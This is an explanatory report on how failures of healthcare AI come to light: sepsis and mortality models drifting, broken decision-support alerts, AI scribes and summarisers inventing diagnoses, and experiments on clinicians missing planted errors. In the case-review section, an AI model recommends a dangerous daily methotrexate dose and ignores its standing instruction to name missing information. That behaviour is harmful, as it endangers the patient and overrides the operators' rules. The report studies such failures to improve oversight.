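# How Failures of Deployed Healthcare AI Become Visible to Health-System Staff

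## What counts as a failure, and what it takes for staff to see it

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, mark suspected bleeds on head scans, draft consultation notes, sort referrals, plan staffing and check bills. Many of these systems run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records and that clinicians use to write notes, order tests and read results. A nurse or doctor can therefore use an AI system without realising it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) lists uneven awareness of AI tools among staff as one reason safety problems go unrecorded.

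A failure occurs when an AI system, as used in its workflow, does not do what the health system relies on it to do, whether or not anyone is harmed. This definition covers model errors, broken connections and correct answers that nobody reads. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar idea at Stanford Health Care, where staff monitor whether a system runs without errors (integrity), whether its outputs stay accurate (performance) and whether it still benefits anyone (impact).

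The definition of failure used here is also wider than the one hospitals use for safety reporting. Joyce and colleagues give the common definition of a patient safety event as a process, act or omission that harms a patient or could do so. This includes near misses, which are errors that could have harmed a patient but did not. It excludes a billing model that miscodes ten thousand claims, which this report counts as a failure.

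### Clinical and operational systems

A clinical system produces output that informs the diagnosis, treatment or monitoring of a particular patient. An operational system helps run the organisation, for example by scheduling, staffing, allocating beds, coding or billing. One piece of software can do both jobs. Stanford's ChatEHR connects language models (AI systems that read and generate text) to the whole patient record. Stanford's Shah Lab lists surveillance for surgical infections among its uses, alongside triaging referrals at a call centre and reviewing held-up bills.

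Some systems have both administrative and clinical effects. ChatEHR also screens inpatients for transfer to a unit at the nearby Sequoia Hospital, which has more rooms and takes less acutely ill patients. The screening is meant to free beds, and Stanford Report (2025) quotes the project's leader, Nigam Shah, on the administrative work it saves. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,700 transfers a year and a saving of about 120 chart reviews a day. But each output concerns one patient, and a transfer changes how closely nurses and doctors watch that patient.

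If such a screen passes a patient who is too ill to move, the error is clinical, and staff at the receiving unit may well notice. Nobody has an obvious reason to complain when it overlooks a patient who could have moved, though a bed stays full for another day. Shah and colleagues have no performance figure for this automation because they introduced it before they began consistently collecting feedback from its users.

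### The forms that failure takes

An outage is the easiest failure to see. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes how staff at some fertility clinics that use cloud-hosted AI to time treatment return to their manual protocols during an outage. This is a nuisance, but everyone knows about it. Most other types of failure can be silent failures, which produce no error message or complaint, so the system appears to work.

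A broken data feed can go unnoticed for months. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts. One had worked in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system generated wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to remark that the data made no sense. The laboratory system was not an AI, but a model that takes laboratory values as inputs would have kept issuing scores based on them. The time between the start of a failure and its detection is the detection delay, which was six months in this case.

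Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives an example of each: a new instrument shifts the laboratory values, or a new treatment guideline changes how the measurements relate to patient outcomes. The software does not detect either change.

Most people think of AI error as a single wrong output. For example, a tool that reads head scans might assign a low probability of bleeding to a patient who is bleeding. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, can also make this kind of error. In tests with simulated conversations, 60 percent of the scribes that Ontario approved recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*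 (2026).

Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that nine of 20 systems in the same tests also made up information and added steps nobody had mentioned, such as a therapy referral or a blood test. The tests took place before routine use, so they show that these errors happen but not how many reach a patient's record.

Shah and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which have no support in the source text, from inaccuracies, which contradict it (for example, a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5). They estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary in a sample of 719 ChatEHR summaries. A reader can confirm an inaccuracy by finding the line in the record that it contradicts, but has to search the whole chart to be sure that a statement is a hallucination.

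Worse performance for one patient group is hard to see from any single case. Owens and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for allocating extra care that used predicted cost as a proxy for medical need, which cut the number of Black patients who qualified by more than half. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that overall accuracy can also look stable while a system serves some ethnic groups worse. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, and accuracy drops from 90 to 70 percent for that group but stays at 90 for everyone else, overall accuracy falls only to 88 percent, a change few people would investigate.

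Finally, staff may not act on a correct output. ChatEHR flags inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care. Shah and colleagues found that 20 percent of the flagged patients whom clinicians confirmed were referred. Some of the others will have had good reasons not to be referred, and the referral rate cannot distinguish them from patients the hospital forgot. Similarly, *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) cites clinicians who receive so many alarms that they ignore them and miss critical cases.

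### Ground truth and calibration

To know that an output is wrong, someone must compare it with the correct answer, called the ground truth or label, such as a confirmed diagnosis. In hospitals, labels often arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Labels took 24 to 72 hours for a transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Using the system can also distort the labels. If a warning prompts treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, the warning will look like a false alarm in the outcome data.

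Even when staff have labels, what they can see depends on the statistic they choose. A risk model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the match between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent will have the outcome.

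Suppose a ward team reviews every patient whose predicted risk is above 20 percent, and the model starts doubling every prediction. The patients' ranking does not change, so the AUROC does not change, but the review list fills with patients whose actual risk is below 20 percent.

Kopanitsa observed a milder version of this in one of the four systems, which predicted deterioration on the wards. Its AUROC was 0.82 in validation before launch and 0.81 in the first six months of use, a drop too small to cause concern. Over the same period its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. A team that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed this problem late.

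### From detection to action

A failure must be detected, then surfaced, then attributed before a hospital can correct it. Detection means that a person or an automatic check registers that something is wrong. Surfacing means that the problem reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Attribution means that someone traces the problem to the AI system or to the way people use it. The hospital can then take the right action, such as repairing a data feed, retraining a model, changing a workflow or switching the system off. Failure visibility is the degree to which failures get through these three steps soon enough for the hospital to act.

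An invented example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. An AI system produces 200 wrong outputs in a year. Clinicians notice 100 of them, report 10, and the safety office traces 5 to the AI. The team in charge of the system therefore sees

5 / 200 = (100/200) × (10/100) × (5/10) = 2.5 percent

of its failures. Nobody in the example is especially careless. The clinicians who noticed an error and did not report it probably corrected the draft or dismissed the alert, and went on to the next patient. That patient was safe, and the organisation learned nothing.

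Because the shares multiply, the weakest one offers the most room for improvement. If clinicians noticed all 200 errors and nothing else changed, the team would see 10 of them, or 5 percent. If clinicians still noticed 100 but reported half of those, it would see 25, or 12.5 percent. (This assumes that the safety office could trace five times as many reports equally well, which is optimistic.)

The example also assumes that the total number of failures, 200, is known. No real hospital has this number, so a team that hears of five failures cannot tell how many it missed. One remedy is the seeded fault, a known error that someone introduces on purpose, under safe conditions, to test whether anyone notices it.

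The HHS Office of Inspector General asked hospitals what had become of patient harm events, whether or not they involved AI, that it had found in an earlier review of Medicare patients. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had failed to capture half of them. Of 266 events, 49 percent were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether another 16 percent had been captured, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and fewer still led to improvements, according to the Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events*. All of these events had harmed a patient. Most wrong AI outputs cause no injury, so it would be surprising if hospitals captured them more often.

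Staff can miss failures even where detection is automatic. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which deals with language-model systems in general, lists alerts that reach the wrong team or no team, and failures that nobody set up an alert for. In its composite example, a system's responses grow longer and longer, and the team finds out three weeks later from a backlog of support tickets.

Failures are also difficult to attribute because the AI is seldom the only thing that went wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative refill of methotrexate, a drug for which confusion between weekly and daily dosing is a known hazard. The medication history is incomplete, the label on a pill bottle from elsewhere gives a daily dose, and the AI's output matches the label. Mui and colleagues propose tracing where the risk entered and how it spread, rather than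 choosing between the AI and the clinician. Hospitals often lack the evidence to do this. Model monitoring shows changes in aggregate and rarely explains a single case, while ordinary safety reports do not usually preserve the input, the output or the version of the model.

### Who can see what

The user at the screen sees each output alongside the patient or the scan, and is often the only person able to compare them at the time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, makes the user less likely to catch an error. Users also see only their own cases, so a radiologist who overrules one false alarm does not know that colleagues overruled forty that week.

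Patients and their families have traditionally detected harm early, as Joyce and colleagues point out, but AI tools are largely invisible to them. A patient may well report a missed diagnosis, but the report won't mention a model the patient didn't know about.

Unlike the user, the monitoring team, where there is one, sees many outputs but no patient. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of aggregate behaviour, and add a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. In their example of a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a safety officer watches for drift. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that some organisations give each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, since each understands a different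 part. Owens and colleagues found no well-established arrangement of this kind among their interviewees, and describe monitoring as work that several professions could do but none has claimed.

The vendor knows which version is running and what changed in the last update, and it may have many hospitals to compare. It has much more difficulty seeing what happens on a particular ward. One of the legal and policy experts Owens and colleagues interviewed contrasted a large academic centre, where people watch how a model performs, with a small community clinic: "It's gonna break in the second place and we're not gonna notice."

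Regulators are the furthest removed from failures in deployed AI. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, according to Joyce and colleagues, so much operational AI has no regulator monitoring it. Hospitals also don't always report harm when they are required to. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, 15 of 94 captured harm events required an external report, and hospitals filed five.

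### Visibility, accuracy and explainability

A more accurate system fails less often, but its remaining failures aren't necessarily easier to see. If one system errs in 5 percent of cases and staff catch nine in ten of those errors, 0.5 percent of cases contain an unnoticed error. If another system errs in only 1 percent of cases but staff catch none of the errors, the unnoticed share is 1 percent, twice as high.

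Evidence from outside healthcare suggests that unnoticed errors are common. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as failures. In 79 percent of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, while 12 percent were plainly visible. The measure is rough, because a failure counts as "invisible" even if the user saw the error and left without comment. Most of the conversations also had only one user turn, which gave the user little chance to object, and in longer ones the invisible share was 50 percent. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the same prompts, failures became much rarer and most of them stayed invisible. No user was there to react to the new answers, so this result is weaker evidence about invisibility than about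 the failure rate.

Explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a system gave an output, is a separate property. Gaube and colleagues list it among the things that effective oversight may require, and it can help: a radiologist who sees which region of a scan triggered an alert can examine that region. But staff can notice an outage without any explanation. And if a hospital's laboratory feed has been wrong for months, an explanation could accurately trace a deterioration model's score to the patient's abnormal blood results, which would make the error more convincing.

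## Case reports: how known failures came to light

A case report reconstructs a single failure: what broke, who noticed and how, how long it had gone on, and what people did about it. Few other kinds of evidence trace a failure from its detection to its cause. The most thorough hospital reports predate the current wave of AI and concern simpler software, alerts that follow human-written rules. These alerts run inside the EHR, depend on the same drug codes and laboratory values as predictive models, and appear on the same clinicians' screens, so they break in many of the same ways.

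### Decision-support alerts at a Boston hospital

In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, was demonstrating the hospital's record system for a comparison of several vendors' products. He chose to show an alert for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. The alert prompts clinicians to order a thyroid test for anyone who has taken the drug for at least a year without a thyroid test in the past year. It did not appear for several test patients who met every condition.

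Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still fired for them. New patients would not have triggered it in their first year anyway. The fault therefore had no visible effect for twelve months. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug.

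To estimate the damage, the team fitted a linear model to the days on which the alert had worked, allowing for long-term growth and quiet weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts over the period of the fault. The actual number was 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. (Fewer patients than that missed a reminder, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.)

The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. One graph immediately stood out because a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while the matching reminders for children aged one, three and four continued as usual. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left both blank. The software treated a blank condition as false, so the rule could never fire. The hospital lost an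 estimated 176,708 reminders over 850 days. The failure had already ended when the researchers discovered it, because someone had removed the two conditions without recording the change.

Two other malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users reported both almost immediately. After a software upgrade, the system issued 1.24 million alerts, compared with the about 381,000 that the team's model predicted. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears. Staff fixed this within a few days.

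The other malfunction began when a server restarted and a drug-classification service stopped recognising any drug as an antiplatelet, the class that includes aspirin. Clinicians then saw advice to start antiplatelet treatment for heart patients who were already taking it. Complaints came early, but the teams involved took 19 days to find the cause and repair it.

Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions that software developers and patient-safety leaders were mostly unaware of. The team also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. When asked how they had found the malfunctions, 24 named reports from users, 14 named their own use of the system, nine named ongoing testing and six named reviews of performance reports. The sample was small and not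 representative. The survey also counted only malfunctions that the officers knew about, which favours the kind that users complain about.

Brigham's record system was home-made, but later work suggests that its faults were not peculiar to it. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including updated codes, software upgrades and errors in moving alerts from one computing environment to another. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases from several organisations in which alerts fired wrongly or failed to fire because of how the software handled the route by which a patient takes a drug.

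### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large vendor of EHR software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Nurses and researchers at the University of Michigan separately noticed problems with the model, from quite different signs.

Three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 admission, the nurses reported that the model was sending more alerts than they could manage, and in April 2020 the hospital paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed that the problem extended well beyond one hospital. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9 percent in the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21 percent in the three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent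 fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

Research brought the missed cases to light. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the Michigan researchers examined the model because nobody had published an independent validation. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). It also raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct, according to *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026). The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83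 that Epic had reported.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A model tested this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases, but in only 63 percent when limited to data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent when limited to data from before they ordered a blood culture.

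Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define and time sepsis. That is fair to Epic, but a hospital buys an early-warning model to learn what its clinicians do not yet know. By that standard, the most damaging figure is Pew's report that the model identified 7 percent of the sepsis patients who did not receive antibiotics in time.

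Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* said customers could already tailor the old version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently alongside it. False alarms remain a burden, since between 13 and 26 percent of flagged encounters involved sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases.

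The new version has also spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original. Michigan itself used the original for its alerts until late 2024. Publishing a failure evidently does not make every hospital with the same software aware of it, or at least does not lead every hospital to act.

### The Penn Medicine mortality model

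Since January 2019, a model at the University of Pennsylvania's health system has estimated, before each outpatient cancer visit, the patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10 percent or more, the system prompts the oncologist to consider discussing the patient's wishes for future care. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 visits from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the model flagged 58.8 percent of the patients who went on to die within 180 days, but from June to December 2020 it flagged 42.3 percent.

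The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate stayed much the same, but they had fewer blood tests and more appointments by video or telephone. The share of visits with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7 to 24.1 percent, and the average predicted risk for those visits was 1.5 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for visits with tests. Some patients without tests were no doubt at lower risk, but missing results can also make a sick patient who stays at home to avoid infection appear healthy.

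Oncologists are unlikely to complain about a prompt that does not appear. The usual performance statistics would not have helped much either. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version of the study, reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk, and a patient whose score drops from 12 to 9 percent no longer triggers a prompt but hardly moves in that ranking.

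KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* credits the discovery to a "routine tech checkup". It gives the decline as 7 percentage points, which matches the drop in the share of visits that the model flagged as high-risk (from 35.0 to 28.2 percent). The share of deaths that the model caught fell by 16.5 points, more than twice as much. Ravi Parikh, the study's lead author, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Parikh and colleagues recommended that health systems consider retraining such models. By then the scores had already begun to recover, presumably because patients had returned to ordinary care in late 2020.

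*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes a similar decline in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the model's false alarms increased and the share of high-risk patients it identified fell. The agency also used the model's scores to define the high-risk group in one of its measures of palliative care quality. That measure shifted as the model drifted, and anyone reading it could have mistaken the shift for a change in care.

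### A false diabetes record in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He did not have diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative error. The next day, at a blood test he had already booked, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his notes together. He then requested his full record and found an entry marked as "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool that summarises incoming documents for general practices.

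The patient had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. The entry omitted this and recorded chest pain (likely angina from coronary artery disease) and type 2 diabetes, with medications and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

A member of staff had noticed the error long before the patient did. Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, told Nolan that the person who reviewed the summary had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off case of human error. Another NHS employee thought such errors "fairly inevitable" if an AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be right. The practice relied on a person to check every document. This check detected the error, but the practice apparently had nothing to catch a correction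 that somebody started and did not save.

The label on the entry also mattered, because without it neither the patient nor the practice would have had reason to doubt his first guess, that it was a clerical mistake. Luck played a part too, since the false diagnosis was one that generates a letter. A false note of angina alone might have stayed in the record until a doctor acted on it.

Other patients have caught errors of this kind. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, warned that AI scribes were recording wrong drug names and diagnoses, and that patients were often the ones who noticed. Examples in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* include a prescribed drug replaced by one with a similar name, and a missing instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine. Patients can spot such errors because they were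 in the room. A patient watchdog mostly hears from patients, though, so its examples probably overstate the share of errors that patients discover.

### Routes of discovery compared

The Epic model appears twice in the table because nurses and researchers found different faults in it.

| Case | What broke | Who noticed, and by what sign | How long it had run | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
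| Amiodarone alert, Boston | A drug code changed and the rule did not | A researcher, by chance, when the alert failed to appear in a demonstration | About 39 months | Staff corrected the rule the next day |
| Lead-test alert, Boston | Two blank conditions disabled the rule | Researchers plotting every alert's history saw a gap | 850 days | Someone had already removed the conditions, without a record |
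| Alert flood, Boston | A software upgrade triggered false reminders | Users, by the number of alerts | A few days | Staff fixed the fault |
| Antiplatelet alert, Boston | A drug-classification service failed | Users, by advice that was plainly wrong | 19 days | Several teams searched for the cause and repaired it |
| Epic sepsis model, excess alerts | Alerts rose sharply in the pandemic | Nurses, by their workload | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission | Michigan paused the alerts |
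| Epic sepsis model, missed cases | The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | Researchers, by comparing scores with outcomes | About three years from release to publication | Epic released a new version; many hospitals kept the old one |
| Penn mortality model | Missing blood tests lowered the risk scores | Researchers in a routine check, by comparing scores with deaths | Less than two years from onset to publication | The researchers urged health systems to consider retraining; scores had begun to recover |
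| London summary | An AI summary contained false diagnoses | First a reviewer, then the patient and a nurse, by a screening letter | Not stated | The practice attributed it to human error |

Users and patients found only failures that put something wrong in front of them, such as a flood of alerts, absurd advice or a strange letter. When something was missing instead, as with the two silent Boston alerts, the undetected sepsis cases and the absent prompts at Penn, someone found the failure while looking at data or, in one instance, while giving a demonstration. These failures lasted months or years, compared with days or weeks for the ones users reported.

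Routine checking uncovered only one of these failures, and that finding was published as a research study. The lead-test failure was obvious on a graph of alerts per day, which requires no ground truth, but nobody had drawn one. Finding the missed sepsis cases took much more work because the researchers needed an outcome for every patient and a defensible definition of sepsis.

### Structured case review

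These accounts are hard to compare because each investigator recorded different things. Surgeons have long addressed this problem with morbidity and mortality conferences, where a team reconstructs a bad outcome without assigning blame and decides what to change. Mui and colleagues propose a version for clinical AI. A review starts when a report, audit or monitoring system reveals an error or near miss. Staff complete a standard intake form and preserve the evidence, a panel from several disciplines reviews the case, and someone tracks the resulting corrections.

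The intake form has twelve fields, which a clinician can fill in without technical knowledge. Five describe the event: a title, how the problem came to light, the setting, the user's role and the clinical context. Another four record the AI tool, its input, its output and what a safe output would have been. The last three cover the observed failure, the potential harm and the literature that shows why the output was unsafe.

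Investigators then add what the clinician cannot see, such as the model version, its settings and the surviving logs. They also record whether existing monitoring should have caught the event and, if so, why it did not. If any of this information is missing, they continue the review and note the gap as a weakness that may itself need correcting.

The earlier cases show why evidence needs preserving. When the Boston team investigated the lead-test alert, the hand-kept log of rule changes had no entries after 2006 and the automatic log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to find the blank conditions. In the London case, "Health Hospital" in "Health City" looks like placeholder text. The tool may have summarised a dummy document, or it may have invented the whole thing. These faults need different repairs, and only the saved input could show which one occurred.

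The panel classifies each event in four linked parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is how the AI or its workflow then produced a risk. The clinical pathway is how the event affected care, and the corrective action is the remedy the panel assigns.

In the methotrexate refill described earlier, the patient is a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who has just changed doctors. Her outside records give a dose of 10 mg but no schedule. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and taking that dose daily could kill her. The AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommended 10 mg daily with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks. Its standing instructions had told it to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on, which included the schedule.

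Mui and colleagues classify the case as follows:

- **Trigger:** the missing schedule, combined with the label on the bottle.
- **Mechanism:** deference to the label, with no recognition of the hazard.
- **Clinical pathway:** an inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it.
- **Corrective action:** an automatic check on how often methotrexate is to be taken, a step to verify the medication history, a warning when outside records are incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar refills.

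None of these corrections changes the model, so a hospital need not wait for the vendor's next version to start on them.

Two clinicians independently classified this case and four others and agreed on all 20 classifications, but this is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable. The raters' initials, SB and PM, match those of Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, two of the framework's authors. The team generated the five cases by prompting AI models, and each contains one fairly plain error. The framework gives examples for each part of the classification rather than a closed list of categories, so there is no obvious way to calculate how often two raters would agree by chance. Because the cases did not come from live care, the review did not depend on a busy clinician first noticing a problem.

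### The failures that case reports leave out

Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens and how, but not how often, because they include only failures that somebody found. If a hospital has 100 failures that annoy users and 100 silent ones, and staff find and report 90 of the annoying failures but only 10 of the silent ones, 90% of its case reports will describe annoying failures. Mui and colleagues expect a similar bias in their own reviews, since clinicians are more likely to refer a near miss when they recognise that an AI was involved. Incident databases contain many more cases, but they also depend on somebody noticing and reporting each failure.

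The selection also affects the recorded durations. The amiodarone alert had been broken for 39 months when Wright happened to demonstrate it. If he had picked another alert, the amiodarone alert might have stayed broken for years longer, and the hospital might never have plotted the other 200. Even that search would have missed some faults, because a gradual decline is easy to overlook on a graph and a rule written wrongly from the start may produce a steady line.

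The hospitals in these reports are also not typical. Brigham, Michigan and Penn employ researchers who study this kind of software and can obtain the data. The Boston team also had the source code and could interview the developers, which a hospital with a commercial record system often cannot do. A small hospital running the same sepsis model could have had the same misses and no one to count them. All the cases also involve clinical systems, where a patient or an outcome can eventually contradict the output. A scheduling or allocation system that gives someone a later appointment is less likely to produce a letter that makes anyone suspicious.

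## Experiments: do clinicians notice when an AI output is wrong?

Unlike case reports, experiments can give a detection rate. Researchers show clinicians a set of AI outputs that includes known errors and count how many of those errors the clinicians correct. The researchers plant the errors in some studies and use the model's own mistakes in others.

### Wrong drafts in the doctor's inbox

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to the messages that patients send through online portals. A clinician checks each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues tested this check in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. In a simulated exercise, they asked 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19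 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65 percent of 20 doctors missed each of four errors in AI drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis error. Between 35 and 45 percent sent each wrong draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited each one but left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of a careful check would count those drafts as safe.

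Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study does not show how many of the same mistakes they would have made unaided.

### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

Trials of AI advice in diagnosis usually have a comparison group, but most score only the doctor's final answer. This shows whether an AI error made the answer worse, but not whether the doctor noticed the error.

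*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 experiment in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. That half scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors whose advice was sound. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group.

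These averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion influences clinicians. Half the cases contained no planted error, and only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

However, a doctor can give the same wrong answer as the AI without copying it, since a hard case can mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the doctor saw an AI assistant's suggested diagnoses. In the other 120, the assistant ran but its suggestions were hidden from the doctor.

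When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57 percent of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 40 percent of the time. Most of the apparent copying might therefore have happened anyway. The remaining gap of 17 points is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with no effect at all. Overall the assistant helped: the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three rose from 62 to 75 percent. (The assistant's maker is among the authors' listed affiliations.)

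### Wrong marks on scans

Radiology has the longest record of such experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review, describes the best-known one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from an AI, as Sánchez points out, and the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

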